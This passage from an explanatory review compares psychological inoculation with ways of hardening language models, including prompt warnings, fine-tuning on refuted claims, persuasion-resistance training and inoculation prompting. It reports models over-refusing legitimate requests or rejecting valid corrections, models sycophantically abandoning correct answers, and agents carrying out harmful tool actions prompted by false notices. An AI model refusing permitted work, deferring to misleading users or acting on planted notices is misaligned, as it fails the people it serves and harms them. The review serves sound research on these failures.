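Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are disinformation, and recall is the share of the disinformation that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. The averages across the five models, calculated from the paper's results, are:

| Instructions | MALINT: without | MALINT: with | Five English collections: without | Five English collections: with |
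|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | .810 | .853 | .717 | .777 |
| Step by step | .797 | .844 | .688 | .771 |
| Detailed reasoning | .844 | .871 | .743 | .786 |

The treatment raised the average in every row. The researchers also tested it in six other languages, using about 500 texts per language from a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation, and the gains were larger. Averaged over all models and instructions, F1 rose from .794 to .911 in German, from .683 to .828 in Spanish, from .716 to .892 in Estonian, from .611 to .749 in French, from .709 to .846 in Polish and from .619 to .735 in Russian.

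The treatment sometimes lowered scores. With the detailed instructions, GPT-4o Mini did slightly worse on MALINT after the treatment (.877 against .887). On a collection of COVID-19 tweets, four of the five models did worse after the treatment with the plain instructions, and the average fell from .78 to .75. Modzelewski and colleagues think short posts give a model too little context to analyze intent.

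Another weakness of F1 as a measure of inoculation is that suspicion alone can raise it. The imaginary treatment from the discussion of signal detection made people flag more of everything without improving their discernment, yet it would raise F1 from .70 to .72. A warning that a text may hide malicious intent could easily have the same effect on a model, and we can't tell from F1 scores alone how much of the gain comes from added suspicion.

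### A prior exposure or more reasoning?

McGuire's students read a weakened attack before a stronger one. In intent-based inoculation, the model reads the full-strength text in the first step and writes an analysis of it. It sees no weaker version beforehand and no new attack in the second step. It also has no belief to defend, since its task is to sort texts into two groups. The procedure looks more like taking notes before making a judgment than like vaccination.

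We would expect some benefit from that alone, because the analysis gives the model several hundred words of its own relevant reasoning to use when it makes the decision, much as a low credibility rating affected the tool calls in *Beyond Belief*. The scores partly support this explanation. On MALINT, the detailed reasoning instructions without inoculation reached .844, almost as good as the plain instructions with it (.853). Over all five English collections, the detailed instructions gave a little under half of the improvement that inoculation gave. But inoculation still helped when added to the detailed instructions, and telling the models to think step by step lowered their scores. So more reasoning isn't enough, and the subject of the reasoning seems to matter.

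One part of the procedure does resemble prebunking. The definitions of the five intents are general lessons about how disinformation works, with examples such as stories that portray NATO as an aggressor. This is close to technique-based inoculation, except that the model gets the lesson together with the text instead of before it. If the definitions cause the improvement, the treatment should help most on texts that fit them. The results are consistent with this. With the plain instructions, the average score on an English collection of the same kind of pro-Kremlin stories rose from .73 to .86, while scores on the tweets about COVID-19 fell. But the texts also differed in length and source, so their fit with the definitions may not explain the difference.

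If knowing the intent accurately protects a model, the model should do better on texts whose intent it has identified correctly. It did in 14 of the 25 combinations of model and intent, but in 10 it did better on texts whose intent it had got wrong. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two groups of texts contain different proportions of disinformation, which affects F1.

A cleaner test would give some models only the warning and others only the analysis. Modzelewski and colleagues report neither condition. They also did not try an analysis of a different text, which a prior exposure would require.

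### Which ingredient does the work?

The strongest evidence for the refuted example comes from a smaller experiment that preceded the main study in *Beyond Belief*. It used 20 notices that the researchers wrote, and one prebunk added a short example to the forewarning, a false demand to re-confirm voter registration with its tricks labelled. On Gemma-2-27B, harmful actions fell from 77 per cent without a message to 44 per cent with the forewarning and 23 per cent with the labelled example, while legitimate actions stayed at 90 per cent or above. On the smaller Gemma model, the example and the forewarning did equally well. On Llama, the forewarning led to fewer harmful actions than the example (20 per cent against 32), but it also cut legitimate actions from 79 to 44 per cent, compared with 60 for the example. The example therefore reduced harmful actions more than the forewarning in only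 one of the three models, and the larger study did not reproduce this advantage with its own prebunks.

Warnings have protected models better than refuted examples have, but it is hard to tell whether they work as warnings or as instructions. Research on people distinguishes forewarning, which means saying that an attack is coming, from advice about how to respond. The successful prompts combined the two. *Beyond Belief* told the model to verify claims before acting, and Han and colleagues told it to fall back on its own knowledge. A model could follow either instruction without using the prediction that an attack was coming. That would explain why the same warning worked so well on GPT-4o and hardly at all on small open models, which may follow system prompts less closely, and why Gemini stopped carrying out so many legitimate requests.

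The reminder in *Beyond Belief* gave no such instruction and predicted no attack, yet on average it worked about as well as the forewarning. In both the reminder and the intent analysis, the model's own assessment of a message was in the prompt when the model had to decide. The evidence so far most strongly supports that assessment and an explicit instruction as the parts that worked, and gives the least support to the weakened attack with its refutation.

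## Does training on refuted falsehoods harden a model?

A warning in the prompt works for one conversation, and only if the model follows it, but fine-tuning affects every later conversation. Researchers have fine-tuned models on debunked claims, misleading arguments and fraudulent notices, and many of these models became much harder to mislead. It is less clear whether they still accept true claims and good corrections.

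Most of the experiments use supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a prompt, x, and the reply that the model should give, y. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the reply's t-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is zero if every probability is 1 and grows as the probabilities fall. It doesn't depend on why the reply is right. If every example that looks a certain way ends in a denial, the model may learn to deny anything that looks that way, true or false.

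### Model immunization

Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected. The political ones had a PolitiFact rating of "false" or "pants-fire", and the health and science ones came from Health Feedback, Snopes and the news agency AFP. Each was labelled false and paired with a correction based on the fact-checker's explanation. The researchers mixed these examples with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection, so the false claims made up 5 per cent of the total. (Their appendix gives 1,847 claims, which would be 5.7 per cent.)

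They describe the objective as penalising the model for endorsing a false claim, but give no formula with a separate penalty. Training with the usual loss makes the correction more probable and therefore makes every other reply, including an endorsement, less probable.

The researchers trained four small models for about two hours each, updating only a small set of added weights. They then tested the models on 200 false claims from outside the training set and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on topics about which people often hold false beliefs. The table gives the percentage of false claims the models rejected and of questions they answered correctly.

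| Model | TruthfulQA: before | TruthfulQA: after | False claims rejected: before | False claims rejected: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 55.8 | 47.5 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 40.1 | 52.5 | 45.8 | 76.0 |

The models' rate of rejecting false claims rose by 30 points on average, far more than chance variation in a sample of 200 would produce. Oddly, three of the four models gained exactly 31.5 points, or 63 claims out of 200, although they started from different levels. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by only half a point on average.

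To test whether the protection extends to other subjects, Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims alone. It then rejected 84.2 per cent of new health claims, 68.5 per cent of science claims and 61.8 per cent of political ones. They take this as a sign that the model had learned general patterns of misinformation as well as particular claims. They don't report how many claims on each subject the model rejected before training. If it rejected about 46 per cent on each, the average for the four untrained models on the mixed set, training on health claims added roughly 23 points for science and 16 for politics.

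The researchers also varied the dose for Mistral-7B:

| False claims in the mix | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untrained model) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

A dose of 5 per cent gives most of the benefit. Doubling the dose from 10 to 20 per cent raises rejection by only 1.5 points and leaves the MMLU score 3.2 points below the untrained model's, so Raza and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 per cent.

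### Would an immunized model reject the truth too?

Raza and colleagues report no test on true claims, so the models may only have become more likely to reject claims in general. They list excessive refusal among the risks of their method, but their training mix makes it more likely than they acknowledge. Every claim that came with a verdict was false, while the truthful examples were questions with answers. A model could therefore fit the training data by learning to deny any claim stated on its own, without learning to recognise hedging, invented citations or the other signs of misinformation that the researchers wanted to teach it.

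The other two tests don't rule this out. TruthfulQA focuses on popular misconceptions, so a model that had simply become more prone to deny claims might well score higher on it. MMLU asks a model to choose among answers, so a habit of denying claims would have little effect there. A better test would add 200 true claims to the 200 false ones, in the same form and on the same subjects.

The experiment also lacks a control model trained on the truthful examples alone. The zero-dose row shows the model before any fine-tuning, so some of the 17-point gain at the 2 per cent dose may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the refuted claims. The further rise from 64.5 to 85.0 per cent is harder to explain that way, because those models all had the same kind of training at different doses. The dose table is therefore decent evidence that the false claims had an effect, though they could still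 have just made the model more suspicious.

### Naming the tactic

Huang and colleagues trained models to resist arguments, using the models' own failures. Their susceptibility test had produced 9,497 cases in which a model first answered correctly and then abandoned that answer. For each model, they used 400 of its failures for training and 100 for testing, and checked that no question appeared in both sets.

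Each training prompt contains an instruction to keep correct answers under pressure, a question, and a misleading argument. The target reply follows a template that states the correct answer, names the persuasion tactic, says that a rhetorical technique does not change the facts, and ends with "I maintain my answer" and the answer again.

In one example, the question is whether cradle cap can make a baby's hair fall out. The correct answer is yes, and the argument for "no" appeals to the relief parents would feel at knowing their baby's hair is safe. The target reply describes the argument as using "no special persuasive tactics", because the message came from the basic version of the test, and adds that the argument relies on emotional framing. The reply never explains how cradle cap causes hair loss, so it rejects the argument without refuting it. It resembles technique-based inoculation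 more than McGuire's refutational defence.

The table gives robustness, the percentage of correct answers that the models kept through four rounds of persuasion. The middle column gives results for the untrained models with a system prompt instructing them to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments".

| Model | Untrained | Instruction only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
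| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

(The starting figures differ from those given earlier for the same models partly because these average over all the persuasive strategies.)

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini almost fully robust and more than doubled Mistral's robustness, but the instruction alone produced over four-fifths of each gain. For the two Llama models, the instruction worked better than the training, which left them below 14 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training or architecture might explain the differences, or that 400 examples were too few. They also used different training methods, OpenAI's own service for GPT-4o-mini and the low-compute method for the rest.

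The results changed again when the models had to state their confidence with each answer. GPT-4o-mini stayed at 98.7 per cent. Mistral fell to 51.2 per cent after fine-tuning, below the 71.1 it reached with the instruction. Llama 3.2-3B rose to 30.5 per cent, compared with 15.6 without fine-tuning. A second set of figures in the appendix puts the fine-tuned Llama models up to one percentage point higher and the larger Qwen about eight points higher, so small differences in the table mean little.

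After fine-tuning, the models still answered 79 to 99 per cent of the questions correctly before any persuasion. The sample included only questions they had answered correctly at first, so some of them may have lost a little knowledge in training. The larger gap in the evidence is whether the models would still accept valid corrections. In every training example the argument was wrong and the right response was to hold firm, and the test also used only misleading arguments.

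### The stubbornness problem

Tan and colleagues call it stubbornness when a model rejects a valid correction and gullibility when it accepts a misleading one. Their test, DuET-PD, measures both with 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety (for example, which of several answers avoids harm). If a model's first answer is right, it faces three rounds of misleading persuasion, and if it is wrong, it gets three rounds of correction. Each message says that a different option is correct and, except in a version that only repeats this assertion, adds an appeal such as evidence or an expert's endorsement. After each round, Tan and colleagues check the model's answer with a hidden question, as Xu and colleagues did.

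GPT-4o gave up correct answers too easily on knowledge questions and resisted valid corrections on safety questions. On knowledge questions it accepted 85 per cent of valid corrections but also gave up 51 per cent of its correct answers. On safety questions it gave up only 12 per cent of its correct answers but accepted only 26 per cent of valid corrections. It therefore kept about 49 per cent of its correct answers on knowledge questions, not the 27.32 per cent that Tan and colleagues report. Their figure is its final score over all the knowledge questions, including the 44 per cent it got wrong at the start.

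Llama-3.1-8B was close to the opposite extreme. On knowledge questions it accepted 98.7 per cent of the corrections and 96.7 per cent of the misleading claims, so it almost always changed its answer, whether the user was right or wrong. If the researchers had tested only corrections, the model would have seemed open-minded.

The bare assertion misled the seven small open models as often as any of the six kinds of appeal, overturning 76 per cent of their correct answers against 66 to 76 per cent for the appeals. This looks more like sycophancy than persuasion. Inoculation that refutes arguments can do little when the user hasn't given any, although training can still teach a model not to defer.

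These models date from 2023 and 2024. Among the small ones, newer versions were often more gullible than older ones on safety questions. For example, Qwen2 gave up 44 per cent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 75 per cent. Tan and colleagues suspect that training on users' preferences made the newer versions more agreeable.

### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues proposed persuasion-balanced training in 2024 to teach models to resist bad persuasion while still accepting good persuasion. Tan and colleagues extended the idea to their knowledge and safety questions with a method called Holistic DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a form of preference training that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023.

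In preference training, each example has a prompt and two replies, one better than the other. The program raises the probability of the better reply, a, relative to the worse one, b. The loss for one example is:

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(a|x) / p₀(a|x) ) − log( p(b|x) / p₀(b|x) ) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and β controls how close p stays to p₀. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. The training includes the bad reply as something to avoid, so the phrase "negative supervision" fits this method better than it fits model immunization.

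Tan and colleagues built pairs of preferred and worse replies, taking the worse ones from Llama-3.1-8B's conversations in the test. For each misleading message, the preferred reply in one pair was a refutation written by GPT-4o-mini. In a second pair, the preferred reply gave the right answer when the question came up again after the refutation. They made matching pairs for valid corrections, in which the preferred reply accepts the correction. With three rounds of persuasion, they had six pairs per question for every technique and direction.

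They trained one version only to resist and another, the holistic one, on both kinds of pair. Both versions also learned from pairs that rewarded a correct first answer. They also tried prompting the untrained model to consider evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information. The table gives the percentage of corrections the model accepted and of correct answers it gave up, on questions it had not trained on. The d′ columns, calculated for this report, treat an accepted correction as a hit and an abandoned correct answer as a false alarm. The d′ values are rough where a rate is close to 0 or 100.

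| Version | Knowledge: accepted | Knowledge: gave up | Knowledge: d′ | Safety: accepted | Safety: gave up | Safety: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.7 | 96.7 | 0.41 | 71.7 | 94.2 | −1.00 |
| Prompt only | 98.6 | 94.8 | 0.57 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 0.26 |
| Trained to resist | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.44 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Holistic | 89.4 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 1.61 |

On safety questions, the model trained only to resist gave up almost none of its correct answers, but it also accepted almost none of the corrections. On knowledge questions, its d′ was practically the same as before training, so it was no better at distinguishing valid corrections from misleading arguments. Adding more resistance-only examples made it even less likely to change its answers. This version would still have ranked first on a test that used only misleading arguments.

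Holistic training worked well on safety questions. The model accepted about as many corrections as before and gave up 14 per cent of its correct answers instead of 94 per cent. Its first answers also improved, from 72 to 89 per cent correct. Tan and colleagues' headline result, a rise in accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21 to 76.54 per cent, reflects both improvements.

On knowledge questions the holistic model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its correct answers, probably because the training taught it how to respond to arguments but not the facts it needed to judge them. It got only 37.5 per cent of these questions right at the first attempt, about the same as before the training, and a model that lacks the relevant facts has little basis for telling a good correction from a bad one. On safety questions, recognising the harmless option may be enough.

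### Refusing to act on a false notice

Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 249 genuine notices and 249 false ones, which were similar to the false notices they had used to test warnings. In each example, the user shows the model a notice, lists the available tools and asks for the action that the notice calls for. For a genuine notice, the target is the correct tool command. For every false notice, the model should take no action and reply with the same fixed sentence, telling the user that the message "shows signs of being false or a scam" and advising them to verify it first. The reply doesn't refute the false notice or correct it.

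They also trained control models on the genuine notices alone, with the same amount of training. They tested all the models on the 204 real attacks from their earlier tests, none of which were in the training data, and on 203 legitimate requests to check whether the models were still useful. The table gives the percentage of requests each model acted on, with and without first being asked about the notice's credibility.

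| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained | Legitimate: untrained | Legitimate: control | Legitimate: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

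The control models took harmful actions more often than the untrained ones. Practice at carrying out genuine requests had made them readier to carry out any request, and with the rating question Llama's harmful actions rose by almost 20 points. Even harmless training data can change how a model behaves, so the missing control in the immunization experiment matters. We should also compare the trained models with both the untrained models and the controls. With the rating question, training reduced Llama's harmful actions by 50 points compared with the untrained model and by 70 compared with the control.

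The training seems to have improved the models' ability to choose when to act, unlike the prompts that the same team tested. When the rating comes first, d′ rises from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. The forewarning had lowered d′ for Llama on the invented notices. Gemma gained protection but refused about one legitimate request in six.

It is less certain what the models learned to recognise. In the training pair that Kanaan and colleagues print, the false notice says that a university is closing immediately and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice is a calm reminder about a volunteer fair. A model could learn from such pairs to refuse urgent messages, which would stop many real scams but not a calmly worded false notice. About three-quarters of the false notices in training were about either consumer finance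 and technology or disaster and health scams. Only 57 concerned education, elections or public services, where a false date or place can look exactly like a real one.

Protection was much weaker without the rating question, although the training examples had not included one. Perhaps the training made the models decline when the prompt contained a sign that something was wrong, such as their own low rating. The rows without a rating are closer to ordinary use, and there the trained Llama model still carried out 71 per cent of the real attacks.

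### New attacks, true items and repeated training

The four experiments differ in how far the test attacks were from the training examples, and in what else the researchers tested:

| Training | What was new in the test | True or legitimate items | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | New false claims, some on new subjects | No true claims | Untrained model |
| Huang and colleagues | New questions, same persuasive strategies | No valid corrections | Untrained model, with and without an instruction |
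| Tan and colleagues | New questions, same persuasive techniques | Valid corrections | Untrained model, instruction, training to resist only |
| Kanaan and colleagues | Real attacks, after training on invented ones | Legitimate requests | Untrained model, training on genuine notices only |

Kanaan and colleagues' test of transfer is the most convincing, because it used attacks that other people had written for other purposes. In the tests by Huang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, language models wrote the persuasive messages for both training and testing from the same instructions, so a trained model might have learned to recognise the style of those messages. None of the four experiments included an attacker who knew about the training and tried to get round it.

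The experiments also leave open whether the refutation matters. The two that included true or legitimate items both produced some discernment, though one used a refutation written for each argument and the other used a single sentence of refusal. To find out what refutations add, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same falsehoods, one with corrections and the other with only the label "false".

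The effect can also vary widely between training runs. Kanaan and colleagues trained each model three times, changing the random starting point and the order of the examples. For Llama without the rating question, harmful actions were on average 27 points lower than in the control, but the 95 per cent interval across runs was from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. A developer who trained a model the same way twice could end up with one version that was well protected and one that was hardly protected. The main results of the other three papers give a single figure for each trained model, so some of the contrast between Mistral and Llama in Huang and colleagues' experiment might disappear if they trained the models again.

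Kanaan and colleagues tested whether a warning in the prompt could make up for weak training. They gave their trained models the report-style prebunk from their earlier tests, with the rating question. Harmful actions fell further, to 12.9 per cent for Llama and 7.4 per cent for Gemma, but the models now carried out only 76.0 and 71.6 per cent of legitimate requests. The researchers advise against combining training with the prebunk.

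## Do the two kinds of inoculation work in the same way?

Treatments based on inoculation have made some people and some language models harder to mislead, but similar results can have different causes. McGuire proposed specific causes for the effect in people, so we can check whether something plays the same role as each one in a language model.

### The ingredients side by side

| Ingredient | In people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Tested or assumed? |
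|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | A belief the person already holds | The answer the model gives in a fresh conversation | Tested as an answer; any stake in that answer is an assumption |
| Threat | Noticing that the belief could be attacked and changed | A warning in the prompt | Warnings tested; no measure of anything like noticing |
| Motivation | Wanting to defend the belief | An instruction to hold firm, or the pressure of the training loss | Assumed |
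| Weakened attack | An argument that arrives with its refutation | A false claim labelled as false | Tested; it added little to a warning in prompts, and training experiments varied its quantity, not its strength |
| Refutation | Reasons why the attack is wrong | The correction in a training example | Tested only together with the false claim |
| Self-produced counterarguments | Replies the person prepares before the attack | Text the model writes before it decides | Tested, but the model wrote it after reading the attack |
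| Spread to new arguments | Resistance to arguments the treatment did not mention | Rejection of claims or messages that were not in the training data | Tested; spread was partial |
| Fading | Protection weakens over days or weeks | A trained response weakens during further training | Hardly tested |
| Boosters | A reminder restores some protection | Another round of training, usually on new falsehoods | Proposed by Raza and colleagues, not tested |

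A warning, a false example and a correction are all text, so researchers can put them into a prompt or a training file. Threat and motivation are states of the reader, and the table has little information about them. Psychologists measure these states with questionnaires. Experimenters could give the same questionnaires to a model, but its answers would be hard to interpret. In Kanaan and colleagues' experiments, models often rated a notice as having low credibility and then followed its instructions. A model might similarly report being motivated to resist persuasion and then give way.

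The row on counterarguments leaves out a difference in timing. McGuire's students had up to a week between the defence and the attack, and he thought they used it to find replies. Models that were protected by their own words, such as credibility ratings or analyses of malicious intent, wrote them after reading the suspicious message. A test closer to McGuire's could have some copies of a model write a defence of their answer before they see any argument against it, and give other copies a ready-made defence, since McGuire also compared writing with reading.

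Even in people, the evidence on this ingredient is mixed. *Research*, a University of Oulu press article, reports that talking to the chatbot Forty built more resilience than reading or writing did, but those differences were not statistically significant in the published analysis.

"Spread" also means different things in the two literatures. McGuire kept the belief the same and changed the arguments against it. Most experiments on models change the claim as well. Raza and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on health falsehoods and then tested it on political ones, which is closer to technique-based inoculation than to a refutational-different attack. To copy McGuire's test, a researcher could refute two arguments for a flat Earth and then present the model with a third.

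### Following an instruction

The simplest explanation for why a protective prompt works is that the model follows it. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and Huang and colleagues got most of their best results just by telling models to keep their correct answers.

An experiment could test whether warnings inoculate models or models are only following instructions. One prompt would warn that misleading arguments are coming, without suggesting a response. Another would tell the model to check every claim against what it knows, without mentioning an attack. If warnings work in models as they are supposed to in people, the first prompt should help, because the model would supply its own defence. If models are only following instructions, most of the benefit should come from the second. The successful warnings described so far combined a warning with instructions.

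Inoculated people, like models, may be following instructions. A reader who learns that "people will try to change your mind" may take it as a request not to let them, and a student in an experiment may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. This could explain resistance when the attack follows within minutes. It is a weaker explanation when the attack comes weeks later, since a person can still resist long after putting the message down, while a prompt affects a model only as long as it is part of the model's input.

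### Learning the reply from labelled examples

Fine-tuning leaves a lasting change, so instruction-following can't fully explain its effect. But we can still explain the result without inoculation theory. The model is trained on many false claims followed by corrections, which makes it more likely to correct similar claims later.

Raza and colleagues describe their own method in nearly these terms, as "training response behavior rather than true–false classification". They also compare it to the way engineers train content filters on labelled examples of offensive text so that they learn to recognise more of the same, a process that can be explained without a theory of persuasion.

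Their requirement that every falsehood carry a label has a parallel in McGuire. Without clear labels, they warn, immunization "becomes poison", much as an argument without its refutation was the disease in McGuire's version. But unlike a refutation, a label doesn't have to persuade the reader. It only has to be in the training data, because the program adjusts the weights towards the target reply whether or not the correction makes sense. A developer who marked true claims as false could train a model to deny them by the same procedure.

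McGuire could also have defended a false belief, but he could not force the student to accept his refutations.

Partial spread to new subjects doesn't decide between the explanations, because both predict it. A better test would use a more unusual result from McGuire's single-session experiment, in which a supportive and a refutational message together protected students against new arguments better than either did alone. If a model only learns to give the kind of reply it was trained on, there is no particular reason to expect the two kinds of text to work better together than separately. A researcher could fine-tune copies of a model on supporting facts, on refutations, on both, and on a double quantity of each kind alone, and then attack the belief with new arguments. The double quantities would control for the amount of text, which McGuire's experiment did not do.

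### Adversarial training

Machine-learning researchers already had a method for hardening models by exposing them to attacks. In adversarial training, the developer trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. The usual objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is the correct output and L is the loss. The symbol δ is a change to the input, S is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, and E is the average over the training examples. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each example, the training program searches S for the change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered input, and searches again because the new weights have different weak points.

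Suppose a tiny model has a single weight, w = 2, and should answer "yes" to the input x = 1. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−wx)), which is about 0.13. Suppose also that the attacker can change x by up to 0.5. Raising x makes the model more certain of the right answer, so the worst the attacker can do is lower x to 0.5, which raises the loss to about 0.31. Adversarial training reduces this worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training would reduce the loss on the original input.

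Adversarial training looks for the strongest attack in the allowed set S, whereas McGuire needed an attack strong enough to alarm people but weak enough to refute. Adversarial training can use a strong attack because each attack is paired with the right answer. If the attack fools the model completely, the loss is large, and so is the correction. But if a student finds the argument convincing and the refutation weak, the treatment has damaged the belief it was meant to defend.

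Adversarial training does limit the attack's strength, but for a different reason. If someone alters a picture of a 3 until it looks like an 8, the label "3" is no longer right, and training on it teaches the model a mistake, so S, the set of allowed changes, must exclude changes that large.

Raza and colleagues distinguish their method from adversarial training, which they say protects a model against typos, paraphrases and strings of characters designed to confuse it. A model trained only against these attacks may still endorse a false claim in clean prose, but the formula doesn't limit S to such attacks. For a language model, "x + δ" could be a question followed by the most persuasive false argument anyone can find.

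Some resistance training is already closer to adversarial training than to a vaccine, because it selects attacks that work. Huang and colleagues trained each model only on arguments that had changed its answers. They chose these arguments once, from a fixed collection, and did not search for new ones as the model improved, so their method covers only part of the adversarial training formula.

The two methods may be less opposed than they look. The best argument for this is that McGuire's attacks were weak because of the refutations that came with them. If so, a strong argument with a thorough refutation could also count as a weakened attack.

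An experiment could measure how much the strength of the training arguments matters. Researchers would rank arguments by how often they persuade the untrained model, train one copy on the least persuasive and another on the most persuasive, and test both copies against new arguments. If inoculation works like adversarial training, the copy trained on strong arguments should resist better. On McGuire's account, strong arguments could do harm if the refutations were inadequate.

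### The case for a real transfer

Raza and colleagues say they base their method on psychological inoculation theory. They summarize the theory as showing that controlled exposure to weakened persuasive attacks builds resistance, and they propose to build resistance in models the same way. Their position rests on three claims, none of which depends on threat or motivation: that models need explicit examples of falsehoods, that misinformation is a matter of language as well as fact, and that researchers need shared collections and tests.

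The second claim has the most in common with recent work on people. Raza and colleagues list six patterns that misinformation tends to follow:

- hedged assertions, such as "some experts believe";
- questions that slip in a false premise;
- invented citations;
- emotive language;
- false balance;
- the suggestion that one event caused another because it came first.

Prebunking researchers also teach people to recognise the techniques of false balance and emotional language. If fine-tuning taught a model to notice them on any topic, it would achieve the aim of technique-based inoculation.

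Their experiment can't show that the model learned the six patterns. The training examples paired claims with corrections, and a collection tagged with the patterns is something they still want the field to build. The model wasn't taught about technique, so it would have had to work out the patterns by itself. They also write that training on health falsehoods alone will not immunize a model against political ones, though the model they trained that way rejected most of the political claims.

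In 2026 Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who has led much of the work on prebunking, and Yara Kyrychenko, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote an invited commentary on Omar and colleagues' test of 20 models. They argued that language models need to be "immunized" against medical misinformation. HealthExec reports that they recommended inoculation prompting rather than training on corrected falsehoods. In inoculation prompting, a developer asks the model to misbehave during training.

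They suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims with a system prompt that tells it to produce misinformation. They write that this could "increase the model's understanding of what health misinformation is". Later, when prompted to be helpful, the model should be more likely to answer truthfully or push back on false claims. They present this as something that could work and report no experiment of their own.

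The proposal is to train on incorrect health information with a system prompt that is meant to make the data safe. This sounds risky, since The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* describes training on such information as one cause of false output.

### What inoculation prompting does

Two teams working separately published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with the correct answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. They repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example and the answers unchanged. With that sentence removed at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

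The training loss explains how this can happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives the first Spanish word a probability p of 0.01 without the extra sentence and 0.9 with it. The word's contribution to the loss, −log p, then falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1. Training also adjusts the model less when the word is more probable. Its push on the word's score, the number the model converts into a probability, is 1 − p, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The extra sentence isn't about capitals, so the model still gives them a low probability and learns to use them.

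To test this account, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" worked almost as well as the direct sentence about Spanish, although its words have nothing to do with Spanish. This supports the account, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the account doesn't explain everything.

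DesPardes' *You Won't Believe This* describes van der Linden's method for people as a warning followed by misinformation too weak to persuade anyone. Inoculation prompting uses neither. The sentence added to the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour without warning that a belief is in danger, and the training answers show that behaviour at full strength, with no refutation or correction. The harmful influence is the training data, not a later attack, and the prompt is present while the model learns from it.

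Strength also matters in the opposite direction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, measured how strongly different prompts brought out an unwanted behaviour before training, and how well each prompt then prevented the model from learning it. The prompts that brought out the behaviour most strongly tended to give the best protection, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four experiments. In a fifth case, none of the prompts brought out the behaviour, so the method could not rank them.

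As far as the papers show, the name "inoculation prompting" doesn't come from McGuire. Daniel Tan suggested it when Wichers and colleagues discovered that another team was testing the same idea, and the Wichers paper cites no work on persuasion in people.

The commentary's account also differs from the one the experiments support. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko expect the model to learn to tell kinds of content apart. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues think the model learns less, because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour. They add that a model may learn to show the behaviour only when something in the prompt calls for it. Such a model would be telling kinds of prompt apart rather than kinds of content, and a user who sends a false claim about vaccines does not say which kind of prompt it is.

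The experiment closest to the commentary's proposal was about sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on maths conversations in which the user proposed an answer and the model praised it. The user was always right, so the model learned to agree. When the researchers added "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts, the model later agreed with fewer wrong answers than a model trained without that instruction. Replacing "behave" with "respond" removed much of the benefit.

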